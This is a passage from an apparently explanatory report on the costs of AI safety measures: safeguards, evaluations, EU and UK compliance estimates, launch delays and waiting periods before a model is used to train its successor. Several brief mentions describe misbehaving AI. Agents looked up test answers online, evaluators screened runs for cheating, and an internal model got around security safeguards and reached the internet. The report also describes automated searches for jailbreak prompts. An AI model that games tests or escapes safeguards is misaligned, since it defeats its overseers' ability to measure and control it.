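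Estimates of how serious the blocking was at launch varied by source. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a statement by Anthropic that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a switch on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its index. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that accepted the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

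The lower score suits a customer who needs Fable 5 itself, and the higher one a customer who would accept any good answer. Testing Fable 5 without its safeguards would miss the problem, because Anthropic found that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests on the topics it tested.

### Turning a lost score into money

To compare a lost score with other costs, an analyst needs to express it in money. Canale suggests working out how much training the lost capability is worth. Larkfield would plot the scores of its smaller and earlier models against the cost of training them. Suppose the plot shows that doubling the training budget adds 7 points. The extra training that would make up for a loss is then:

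Cost of regaining the score = training cost × (2^(points lost ÷ 7) − 1)

| Points lost | Extra training needed | Cost to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | $4 million |
| 1 | 10.4% | $20.8 million |
| 7 | 100% | $200 million |

Even a small loss of capability is expensive, because Larkfield's model cost 200 million dollars to train, but it may be too small to measure. On a test with 1,000 questions and a score of 80 per cent, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a result, is about 1.3 points. A difference of that size is worth more than 25 million dollars on Larkfield's curve, so the test could easily miss a loss worth 4 million. A larger test, or a comparison of the two models question by question, would reduce the error.

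The cost of extra training is the right figure only if Larkfield would pay for it. Suppose customers value the weaker model at 3 million dollars less in total. Larkfield would do better to leave the model as it is than to spend 4 million regaining the score, so the lost capability costs 3 million. If customers valued the difference at 10 million, the extra training would be worth buying, and the lost capability would cost 4 million. The analyst should use the smaller figure and never add the two, since customers do not suffer a loss that Larkfield has repaired.

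Customers' willingness to pay is harder to measure than a point on a curve. The analyst could compare the prices of stronger and weaker models, but those prices also reflect speed and reputation. A survey or a trial with real customers would be better, especially if it used the tasks they need. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports an average loss of 11.4 points across three tasks, but a price based on that average would be badly wrong for a customer who uses only one of them.

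The running cost of safeguards needs no such conversion. If Larkfield spends 100 million dollars a year on computing to serve its customers, safeguards that add 1 per cent cost 1 million a year. Safeguards that add 23.7 per cent, as Anthropic's 2025 version did, would cost 23.7 million. Larkfield pays this cost for as long as the model is in use, whereas it bears the 4 million cost of lost capability once per model.

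Wrongly blocked requests also have a cost. Suppose customers send Larkfield's model a billion harmless requests a year and value each answer at 10 cents more than they pay for it. If the safeguards refuse 0.05 per cent of these requests, customers lose $50,000. If they refuse 5 per cent, customers lose $5 million. Passing that 5 per cent to a weaker model, whose answers are worth 6 cents more than their price, reduces the loss to $2 million.

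This calculation assumes that blocked requests are spread evenly among customers. If most come from biologists, the model may become useless to them, and they would then also lose the value of the requests that the safeguards would have let through.

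## What safety evaluations cost

The tests that led Anthropic to block most biology questions on Claude Fable 5 cost money too. Suppose Larkfield spends 3 million dollars on safety evaluations of its new model, or 1.5 per cent of what it spent on training. The bill has seven items, shown here in thousands of dollars:

| Item | Paid once | Paid for each version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the tests | 800 | 100 | 900 |
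| Computing to run the model | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Expert time | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Human comparison groups | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Outside evaluators | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Secure access | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Writing up | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

Building a safety test takes skilled labour. Specialists write tasks that would bring out a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, and work out how to score each attempt. For *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a test of advanced mathematics rather than safety, experts with at least a doctorate prepared 341 tasks, and a second expert reviewed each one. Even a ready-made test needs work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported that setting up one public test could take a person a week before the team wrote software to simplify the job.

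Experts are still needed once the tests are running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures the length of task a model can complete. Staff first choose suitable tools for the model using a small set of practice tasks, then run it six times on each real task, for about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take a day, but software breaks and tasks need fixing. Several people then check suspicious runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and if it delays a launch, the evaluation bill does not include the cost of that delay.

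Evaluators use human comparison groups to measure how hard a task is, or how much a model helps someone who uses it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least 50 dollars an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least 8,000 dollars. At that rate, three attempts at each of ten such tasks would cost 240,000 dollars. The total would be 720,000 dollars at 150 dollars an hour, the rate METR used to price human work in a study reported by The Decoder.

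Secure access is on the list because outsiders often cannot test the public version of a model properly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports, for example, that Fable 5's safeguards kept several organisations from evaluating it fully. A developer that wants a full outside test has to provide a less restricted version and make sure nobody steals or misuses it.

If Larkfield releases three updated versions in the same year, it pays the 1.2 million once and the 1.8 million four times. That comes to 8.4 million dollars, or 2.1 million per version. A minor update may cost less, because the developer can rely on earlier work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 drew on the company's assessment of Fable 5, which was the more capable model overall.

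The one-off costs can recur, however, because models become too capable for existing tests to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could only place the model's limit between 5 and 66 hours of human work. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If Larkfield has to replace its tests every year, the 1.2 million is a yearly cost.

### The Future Society's estimate

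The best-known estimate for large models dates from December 2023, when EU negotiators were deciding how strictly the AI Act should treat general-purpose models. The Future Society priced the European Parliament's version, the strictest then under discussion. It estimated costs for models of several sizes, measured by the number of calculations used in training:

| Training calculations | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
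|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €823,662 | €60.7 million | 1.36% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234.5 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1,414,243 | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society printed 1.34 per cent in the top row because it rounded each of the three parts down before adding them.

The internal evaluation costs five people's salaries for three months. Three are operations and legal staff on 200,000 euros a year. The other two are researchers on 424,906 euros, the highest salary The Future Society found, which came from an Anthropic job advertisement. An external evaluation of a model in the top row takes ten days of expert work at 3,000 dollars a day, a month's work by one and a half of the developer's own staff, and 30,000 euros in other fees. The total is about 92,000 euros, which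 the estimate multiplies by 1.1 because one model in ten would fail and need a second evaluation. At 10^26, the external evaluation takes three months and nine models in ten fail the first time. The 360,000 euros comes from earlier figures for high-risk AI systems.

Several of these assumptions make the total an underestimate of what evaluations cost. The internal figure covers only salaries, not computing or human comparison groups. It also excludes the testing that developers already did, which a company with no testing team would have to pay for as well.

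The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute, while hardware costs rise tenfold. The falling share in the last column follows largely from these assumptions. The result for the biggest models is still fairly robust. The share at 10^26 would be 0.11 per cent if evaluation time doubled at each step, and 1.9 per cent if it rose tenfold.

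The size of the investment matters much more. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, arguing that frontier developers could not rent enough and needed the capital up front. But a developer can use the same chips for its next model. If the hardware lasts four years and the final training run occupies it for three months, that run uses up a sixteenth of the hardware's value.

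The investment also includes 41.4 million euros for staff, which is half of OpenAI's payroll in 2022. The Future Society used this sum for every size of model, so it makes up two-thirds of the investment at 10^24. Changing the two assumptions gives very different shares:

| Training calculations | As published, recalculated | One-sixteenth of the hardware | One-sixteenth of the hardware, no staff |
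|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.36% | 1.9% | 64% |
| 10^25 | 0.42% | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| 10^26 | 0.07% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The last column compares the cost with only the hardware and energy for the final training run. It leaves out staff, which every company needs to train a model, so 64 per cent is an extreme figure. With a payroll of 3 million euros included, the share at 10^24 would be 19 per cent.

The Future Society was also campaigning for stricter rules than those under consideration, in the same memo that called the compliance costs "negligible". The high salaries it assumes raise the estimated cost, while its treatment of hardware lowers the share. Because the memo's assumptions are published, anyone can change them, and the share stays low for the largest models. But the costs are not negligible for a small company with a model at 10^24 FLOP.

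The final AI Act does not require most such companies to run evaluations. According to CSIS, it requires them only for models that reach 10^25 calculations or that the EU's AI Office designates. Other general-purpose models above 10^23 calculations need technical documentation and a copyright policy.

### Computing bills since 2025

The Future Society left out computing costs, but developers and researchers have since published some of them. Most of the published figures are for agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Kapoor and colleagues spent about 40,000 dollars on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine public tests, or less than 2 dollars a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of these tests at roughly 800 dollars. Longer tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through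 a software test cost over 2,200 dollars for the most expensive model, and a developer may need dozens of passes while building an agent.

These tests measure general ability, but tests for dangerous abilities cost similar amounts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 50 million tokens, or short pieces of text, on each attempt at a hacking task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about 10 dollars a run and a maximum below 60 dollars. A thousand runs would cost about 10,000 dollars, a tiny amount compared with Larkfield's 200 million.

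Failed runs tend to cost more than successful ones. Arnal and colleagues spent $125,606 testing nine models, with a limit of $200 per attempt. A successful run cost $28 on average and a failed one $57, because a model that cannot find the answer keeps trying. A developer testing for dangerous abilities hopes the model will fail, so the reassuring result is likely to cost more.

Stopping the runs early would save money but could hide a danger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how long a hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete four times out of five. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. In one simulated attack on a network, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. If Larkfield used the lower limit, it might release a model that a criminal with a slightly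 larger budget could use for such an attack.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but multiplies the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running the whole $40,000 project eight times would cost $320,000. Not every test needs repeating. When Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times on 72 problems, each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. Larkfield could repeat a small sample first and pay for more runs only if the results vary.

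Cheaper computing may not reduce the total cost of evaluations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of testing was rising even as the price of a given level of ability fell. It attributed the rise to demand for better models, which are larger and reason for longer.

A developer also has to test its safeguards, which can take far more computing. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia chip, to search automatically for prompts that would get past GPT-5.6's safeguards. Hugging Face's price is 1.50 dollars an hour for a weaker chip and 2.50 dollars for a stronger one. At those rates, the search would have cost between 1.05 and 1.75 million dollars. The Future Society estimated the draft law's total added cost for GPT-4 at about 1.1 million.

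### Paying people to test

Recent evaluations have been shorter than The Future Society assumed, but some have involved many more people. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the details from developers' own reports. METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5 and three weeks to evaluate GPT-5. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had more than 70 experts look for weaknesses in GPT-5 over several weeks. If 70 experts each worked five days at The Future Society's daily rate of $3,000, they would cost $1.05 million.

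That calculation is rough because the number of days is a guess and Microsoft may not have charged OpenAI. Public figures for outside evaluators' fees are scarce. In 2023, academics and non-profit groups did most of this work, so The Future Society had to guess what commercial evaluators would charge.

Government institutes publish their budgets but not their cost per model tested. The UK's science department, DSIT (2025), allocated AISI 66 million pounds for 2025/26 and 60 million a year after that. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and DSIT says AISI has tested more than 30 models. Dividing the annual budget by 30 would not give the cost of testing a model, because the 30 models appear to be the total since the institute began and the budget also pays for research.

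The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop. Its parent agency, NIST, plans to raise that to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year.

If a public institute did the $400,000 of outside testing on Larkfield's model for free, Larkfield's cost would fall to $2.6 million, but the cost to society would stay at $3 million unless the institute could do the work for less.

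How much a law adds to the cost of safety evaluations depends on what it requires. California's SB 53 requires a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but not to use them. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 against its voluntary policy and its legal compliance framework in the same set of evaluations, so SB 53 probably added little to its testing costs. Illinois requires outside evaluation, which would add 400,000 dollars per version for a developer like Larkfield if it had not planned to use outside evaluators.

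The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for outside evaluators. CSIS notes exceptions for a model similar to one already considered safe enough and for a developer that cannot find suitable experts. Assuming that every signatory pays for an outside evaluation of every version would therefore overstate the cost.

### A share of what?

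The choice of total matters for evaluation costs just as it does for safety's share of computing. Suppose Larkfield owns chips that cost 1.6 billion dollars, spends 800 million a year on research and development, and has a yearly revenue of 600 million:

| Compared with | Evaluation cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All its chips, $1.6 billion | $3 million, one version | 0.19% |
| This model's training run, $200 million | $3 million, one version | 1.5% |
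| A year's research and development, $800 million | $8.4 million, four versions | 1.05% |
| A year's revenue, $600 million | $8.4 million, four versions | 1.4% |

Annual revenue has to be compared with the cost of all the evaluations in that year. If Larkfield divided the cost of only one evaluation by its annual revenue, it would get 0.5 per cent and understate the burden by almost two-thirds.

The percentage depends on what the cost is compared with. The Future Society's estimate of 1.1 million dollars for GPT-4 is 0.22 per cent of the investment, and about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 490 million dollars OpenAI spent on staff, computing and data in 2022. It is 1.1 to 2.2 per cent of the cost of training a leading model, which Hugging Face puts at 50 to 100 million dollars. The full requirements of SB 53 apply only to developers with revenue above 500 million dollars, so even The Future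 Society's larger estimate for a model trained with 10^26 operations would be at most 0.3 per cent of such a developer's revenue.

The right comparison depends on the decision. Larkfield's managers can compare the cost of an evaluation with the cost of the model when they plan the project. A legislator who worries that a rule will slow research should compare the cost with the research budget, and one who wants to know whether a company can afford the rule should look at the company's revenue and cash. These percentages can't establish whether the evaluation is worth having, because they don't measure its benefits. Even 0.07 per cent of an investment is wasted on a test that could never detect anything, though 40 per cent may be justified for a test that prevents an epidemic.

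A bill in Michigan would require outside evaluations from developers that spend more than 5 million dollars on computing for a model and more than 100 million on computing for all their models over 12 months. For a company just above both limits, a 3-million-dollar evaluation would be 60 per cent of the cost of computing for that model but 3 per cent of the year's total. Both percentages are reasonable measures, so opponents and supporters of the bill could each quote the one that suits their case.

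### The burden on small developers

Much of the cost of a safety evaluation doesn't depend on the size of the company. Suppose a start-up with 20 employees spends 5 million dollars training a model and wants to run the same tests as Larkfield. It pays the same 1.2 million to set them up, but its other costs are 800,000 instead of 1.8 million because its model is cheaper to run and needs less expert time. The total of 2 million is a third less than Larkfield's, but equals 40 per cent of the start-up's training cost, compared with 1.5 per cent for Larkfield.

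Larkfield can also spread the 1.2 million dollars over four versions, at 300,000 each, while the start-up may release only one. The start-up has to pay for its evaluation before it has sold anything. If investors gave it 8 million dollars, the evaluation would use a quarter of that.

Sharing tests would help small companies most. If a public institute supplied the tests and the human comparison results, the start-up would avoid 1.05 million dollars in one-off costs, cutting its bill to 950,000 dollars, or 19 per cent of its training cost. Larkfield would save the same amount, but its bill would fall only from 1.5 to about 1 per cent of its training cost. The saving to society could be larger than either company's, because several companies would no longer build the same tests separately. Hugging Face also argues for sharing results, because developers, academics, auditors and journalists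 often pay to run the same test on the same model.

Sharing a test can make its answers public, which makes the test less useful. Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up a test's answers online instead of doing the tasks. The institute would therefore have to keep its tasks secret and run them itself, which would move more of the cost to taxpayers.

Legislators can also exempt small companies, as California does with its revenue limit. The EU's limit of 10^25 calculations applies regardless of revenue, so even a small company has to evaluate a model that exceeds it. An exemption removes the cost of the evaluation, but it also allows any harm the evaluation would have prevented. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that covered only the most expensive models, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. If the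 start-up's model is designed for biology, a revenue exemption could leave out one of the models most in need of testing.

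## Delay, lost products and other indirect costs

Safety evaluations take time as well as money. Suppose Larkfield's new model would earn a profit of $1 million a day. If its $3 million evaluation delays the launch by 30 days, Larkfield loses $30 million in profit, ten times the price of the evaluation.

The 30 million is an opportunity cost. An opportunity cost can far exceed the direct cost, because the direct cost depends on how much work a safety measure takes, while the opportunity cost depends on the value of what that work delays. Indirect costs can be large for the same reason. A hospital that wants Larkfield's model doesn't pay for the tests, but it goes without the model for a month.

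Safety rules can prevent some products from being made. Suppose Larkfield plans a small model for diagnosing a rare disease and expects a profit of 1 million dollars. The model would be worth 9 million dollars more to patients and hospitals than they would pay for it. If a rule requires 2 million dollars of extra tests, Larkfield drops the project. It spends nothing on compliance, so a sum of compliance costs would be zero, but society loses 10 million dollars, minus any harm the model would have done.

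### Pricing a 30-day delay

During Larkfield's 30-day delay, some customers buy from rivals, whose profits rise by 20 million dollars. That part of Larkfield's lost profit is a transfer to the rivals. No company earns the remaining 10 million, which serves as a first estimate of the cost to society.

The estimate assumes that rivals make as much profit on these customers as Larkfield would have. It also leaves out what customers lose, and it counts a postponed sale as a lost one. Suppose 6 million of the 10 million would come from companies that want a single job done, such as translating an archive. They buy a month later, and at 10 per cent interest a year the wait costs Larkfield only about 50,000 dollars. A subscriber who pays by the month, by contrast, never buys the missing month. With invented figures for the customers' losses, the account looks like this:

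| Effect of the delay | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's profit during the 30 days | −30 |
| Rivals' extra profit | +20 |
| First estimate | −10 |
| Profit on sales that Larkfield makes a month later | +6 |
| Loss to customers who wait or go without | −5 |
| Loss to customers who settle for a rival's less suitable model | −3 |
| Fuller estimate | −12 |

The first estimate was fairly close only because its omissions nearly cancelled out. The customers' loss could be several times as large if no rival had a comparable model, but the cost to society would be close to zero if nearly all the sales were postponed and the customers were in no hurry.

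### Frontier Economics' model for the UK

The British government commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to model indirect costs for the whole AI industry. The resulting report, *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), compares two options with having no new AI rules. Under the first, a central regulator would apply rules like those in the EU's AI Act. Under the second, existing regulators would each handle AI in their own sector, and every AI firm would have to meet some minimum requirements.

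The model starts with compliance costs, based on the task times from the study by Renda and colleagues, and then follows the reactions of firms, investors and customers. Most of the steps rest on assumptions:

| Effect | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Banned products | 3.25% of AI firms close under a central regulator, 1.62% under sector regulators | Risk levels and percentages from the government department |
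| Higher prices | Firms pass on half of their compliance costs | Middle of a wide range of estimates, none of them for AI |
| Firms leaving the market | A firm closes if the remaining cost exceeds its profit, set at 10% of revenue | UK profit statistics |
| Less research | Firms take part of the remaining cost from their research budgets | Interviews |
| More trust | Up to 0.5 points on a five-point scale for each measure | Interviews |
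| Uncertainty | Venture investors change how much they put into small and medium-sized firms, but large firms are unaffected | Research on firms in Spain |

A small firm with two high-risk products would pay £67,812 to comply with the central regulator's rules. If it passed half of this cost on to customers, it would need a profit of more than £33,906 to stay open, which at a 10% profit margin requires revenue of about £339,000. Frontier Economics found that small firms would be the most likely to close.

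Bans had a much larger effect on the market than any other measure. Because the model removes the same percentage of small, medium and large firms, a central regulator's bans would cost the industry 3.25 per cent of its revenue, or about £370 million of the £11.4 billion projected for 2023. The loss under sector regulators is half as large because, as the consultants acknowledged, they assumed that those regulators would ban half as many firms.

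Sector regulators would impose a higher total compliance cost than a central regulator and drive more firms out of the market, because the minimum requirements apply to everyone. But compliance would reduce the industry's revenue more under a central regulator, which would drive out more of the firms with high-risk products, and those firms have larger revenues. An official who compared only compliance costs would therefore choose the central regulator and overlook the larger loss of revenue.

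The model has weaknesses beyond its guesses. It counts all the revenue of a closed firm as lost, although some customers would buy from the firms that remain. It also leaves out any compliance cost that a firm can neither pass on nor take from research, on the grounds that this cost is effectively a transfer, like a tax. But a tax is a transfer because the government receives the money, while compliance spending goes on tests and staff time that could have been used for other work. Society bears that cost whether shareholders or customers pay.

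The consultants' treatment of prices is also inconsistent. They assumed that every £1 of price increases would cost the industry 50 pence in revenue, but they put the elasticity of demand at about −0.7. At that elasticity, a 1 per cent price rise reduces the quantity sold by 0.7 per cent, so revenue would rise by about 0.3 per cent.

Frontier Economics estimated the return on research by dividing the profits of small and medium-sized firms by the venture capital invested in such firms a year earlier, which gives 37 per cent for 2020. This method attributes all the profit to one year's investment, including profit from products that firms built long before, and Frontier then applies the result to large companies as well. Its forecast of venture capital is equally weak. Investment rose by 28 per cent in 2020 and fell by 5 per cent in 2021, and Frontier assumes that the average growth of 11.6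 per cent a year will continue until 2032.

One main conclusion was that greater trust could significantly offset the costs of regulation. The consultants assumed that bans would raise every customer's trust by 0.25 points, and that transparency rules would raise it by 0.5 points for the 47 per cent of the market they cover. Together these give an average gain of nearly 0.5 points. The package contains six measures, and the published figure for a central regulator, 0.08, is that sum divided by six. Three of the six have no effect on trust, so leaving them out would double the estimated gain.

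The estimate would be unreliable even with correct arithmetic, because the points come from a few conversations. The consultants called the finding indicative and asked for more research. They also warned that revenue is a poor stand-in for the cost to society. It omits the loss to customers who still buy at a higher price, and the lost productivity at businesses that use AI. On balance they thought the model understated the cost of regulation, though it did not count the harm that regulation would prevent.

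### The competitiveness argument

So far, a sale that moves to a rival has counted as a transfer. A legislator may count it as a loss if the rival is foreign. If Larkfield is American and the 20 million dollars in profit goes to Chinese companies, the world as a whole loses nothing, but the United States loses that amount. An assessment therefore has to state whose gains and losses it counts.

Much of the opposition to AI rules comes from concern about foreign rivals. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act weakens American companies in their competition with China. The Act applies to any developer whose AI reaches users in the EU, and most of those developers are American. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations, seven are American and only one is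 European. American chatbots receive more than 95 per cent of Europe's chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03 per cent. American companies therefore have to spend money on compliance that Chinese companies can put into research and new markets.

Nagrath also points to the fines, which can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. For Microsoft, which had revenue of 281.7 billion dollars in its 2025 financial year, the maximum fine would be 19.7 billion, more than the 13 billion a year it was then earning from AI.

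These facts show that American companies will pay most of the compliance costs, but the article doesn't estimate how large those costs are. The Future Society's highest figure, about 1.4 million euros for a very large model, is far too small to determine which company leads when competitors spend billions. Companies that obey the law pay no fines, and a fine only transfers money from shareholders to the public. Fear of a fine could still keep a product out of Europe, which would be a real loss to European customers. American companies pay more mainly because they sell more in Europe, and the Act gives Chinese companies no advantage there, since any that sold there would have the same duties.

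Delay is a stronger basis for the argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A rule that cost a company $1 million and delayed it by six weeks could affect its competitive position much more than one that cost $20 million and delayed it by a day.

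Supporters of regulation reply that rules can increase demand, because people buy more of a product they trust. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, but there is little evidence for it. A British government advisory body told Frontier Economics that regulation might raise trust by a relatively small amount, and that the effect on what people buy was uncertain. Experts the firm interviewed expected transparency to help most, provided companies did not treat it as a formality.

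They also reply that a rule costs each company less when all its competitors must follow it too. If a law makes Larkfield and its rivals all wait 30 days, customers have no newer model to switch to, so many of them keep paying for Larkfield's old one. If those payments bring in 20 million dollars of profit that Larkfield would have lost by waiting alone, the delay costs it 10 million instead of 30 million.

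Customers, however, are worse off than when Larkfield waited alone, because they can no longer buy a new model from a rival. A company's support for such a rule is therefore poor evidence of the rule's total cost. The saving disappears if the law does not apply to a large competitor.

### The proposed waiting period

Amodei proposed a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and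 competitors. A shorter period makes sense if acting alone costs a company more than obeying a common rule.

The cost of a waiting period depends on what it blocks. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the blogger annawang distinguishes between blocking a model's release, its use inside the company and the training of later versions. Amodei's proposal restricts only one internal use, so Larkfield could sell its new model during the wait and would not lose 60 days of sales. Its researchers would have to work with the previous model, however, and the next one would arrive later:

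Delay to the next model = wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

If the new model would make Larkfield's research 20 per cent faster, the work Larkfield does during a 60-day wait would have taken 50 days with the model, so the next model is 10 days late. If the new model would triple the speed of research, the same work would have taken 20 days, so the next model is 40 days late. At a million dollars a day, the delay costs Larkfield between 10 and 40 million dollars, part of which is again a transfer to any rivals that do not have to wait.

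The formula covers only one wait. A late model also postpones the faster research it would have made possible, and every later generation has its own wait. Two analyses estimated the combined effect:

| Analysis | Wait | What arrives later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 60–90 days | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| Lifland | 60–90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
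| Lifland | 14 days | AI that fully automates AI research | 2 weeks |
| Lifland | 14 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| Gould and Bostock | 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Gould and Bostock | 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) stresses that the figures are medians with high uncertainty and assume a wait for every small improvement from January 2027. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that the effect is limited because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. The two analyses do not independently confirm each other, since both rely on forecasting models from the AI Futures Project.

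Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a delay that Amodei called very substantial. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Both assessments can be right, because a company can lose many customers when a launch slips by six weeks, even if the date at which AI becomes dangerous barely changes. An analyst therefore needs separate figures for the delay to a product and the delay to AI progress in general.

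### Data for a price

Nobody has published enough data to estimate the cost of the 60 to 90 day wait. The most important missing figure is how much a new model speeds up research compared with the one before it. Developers could measure this by giving similar projects to teams using the old model and teams using the new one. An analyst would also need to know how often a new model is capable enough to trigger a wait, what customers lose for each day the next model is late, and how much business would go to developers the law doesn't cover.

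The delay a law adds depends on the baseline, meaning how long a company would wait without the law. If Anthropic would keep its 14-day wait anyway, a 60-day rule adds 46 days for Anthropic and 60 for a company that would not otherwise wait. Developers also delay models for their own reasons. OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). An analyst should not count such delays as costs of a later law.

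Share prices are another possible source. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors who expected the 14-day wait to be very costly would have sold. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei had also proposed a law for Anthropic's rivals in the same essay.

### Who loses and who gains from the same days

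Even a perfect estimate of the delay would not settle whether it is a cost or a benefit, because some people want models sooner and others want more time to prevent risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For a patient in that position, delaying a model may delay a cure. Amodei also argues in the essay for slowing down so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

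Suppose Larkfield's next model arrives 10 days late. A company that would have used it to develop a drug loses 10 days, while a bank gains 10 days to repair weaknesses in its software before criminals can use the model to find them. The company's loss belongs on one line of the account as a cost, and the bank's gain on another as a benefit. They are not a transfer, because the two amounts need not be equal. If the analyst records only the cost, every delay looks wasteful, and if only the benefit, a longer delay always looks better.

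The design of the rule affects both lines. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes letting a developer use a model to build its successor only after the public has had it for at least 90 days. Customers would have the new model during the wait, and its developer could learn from problems that appear in ordinary use. But criminals might also use the model against the bank sooner than if the developer had kept it in-house.

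The benefit also depends on what people do with the time. If the bank repairs nothing in the 10 days, the delay only postpones the attack. annawang's version of the rule requires developers to spend the wait testing the model for safety. Critics who want a much longer delay doubt that a few weeks would be enough for the most important work. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses 14 days as inadequate. If they are right, the first 14 days could be worth very little on their own, and an analyst could not estimate the value of a longer delay by multiplying the value of a short one.

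## How accurate cost estimates have proved

It is too early to say whether forecasts of what AI safety laws would cost were right. But researchers have compared officials' forecasts for older rules on pollution, workplace safety and cars with what companies later spent. Their results give analysts some idea of how far to trust a new forecast.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, collected 28 rules, mostly American, for which both a cost forecast and a later cost figure existed. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three. In its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*, the White House Office of Management and Budget found less of a pattern among 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996, some of which were also among the 28. Both studies counted a forecast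 as accurate if the later figure was within 25 per cent of it.

| Forecasts | Too high | Too low | Accurate or not judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of 28 rules, mostly American | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Costs of 47 US federal rules | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| Benefits of the same 47 rules | 19 | 2 | 26 |
| Costs of 8 UK rules | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Four of the 16 overestimates in the second row come from a single study of household appliances. Without that study, the Office of Management and Budget would have counted 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates. The office's clearer finding was that agencies overestimate benefits.

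None of these samples is random, because researchers study the rules that have data. The 47 rules were less than a tenth of the major rules issued in those years. The later cost figure is also an estimate, because nobody can observe what companies would have spent without the rule.

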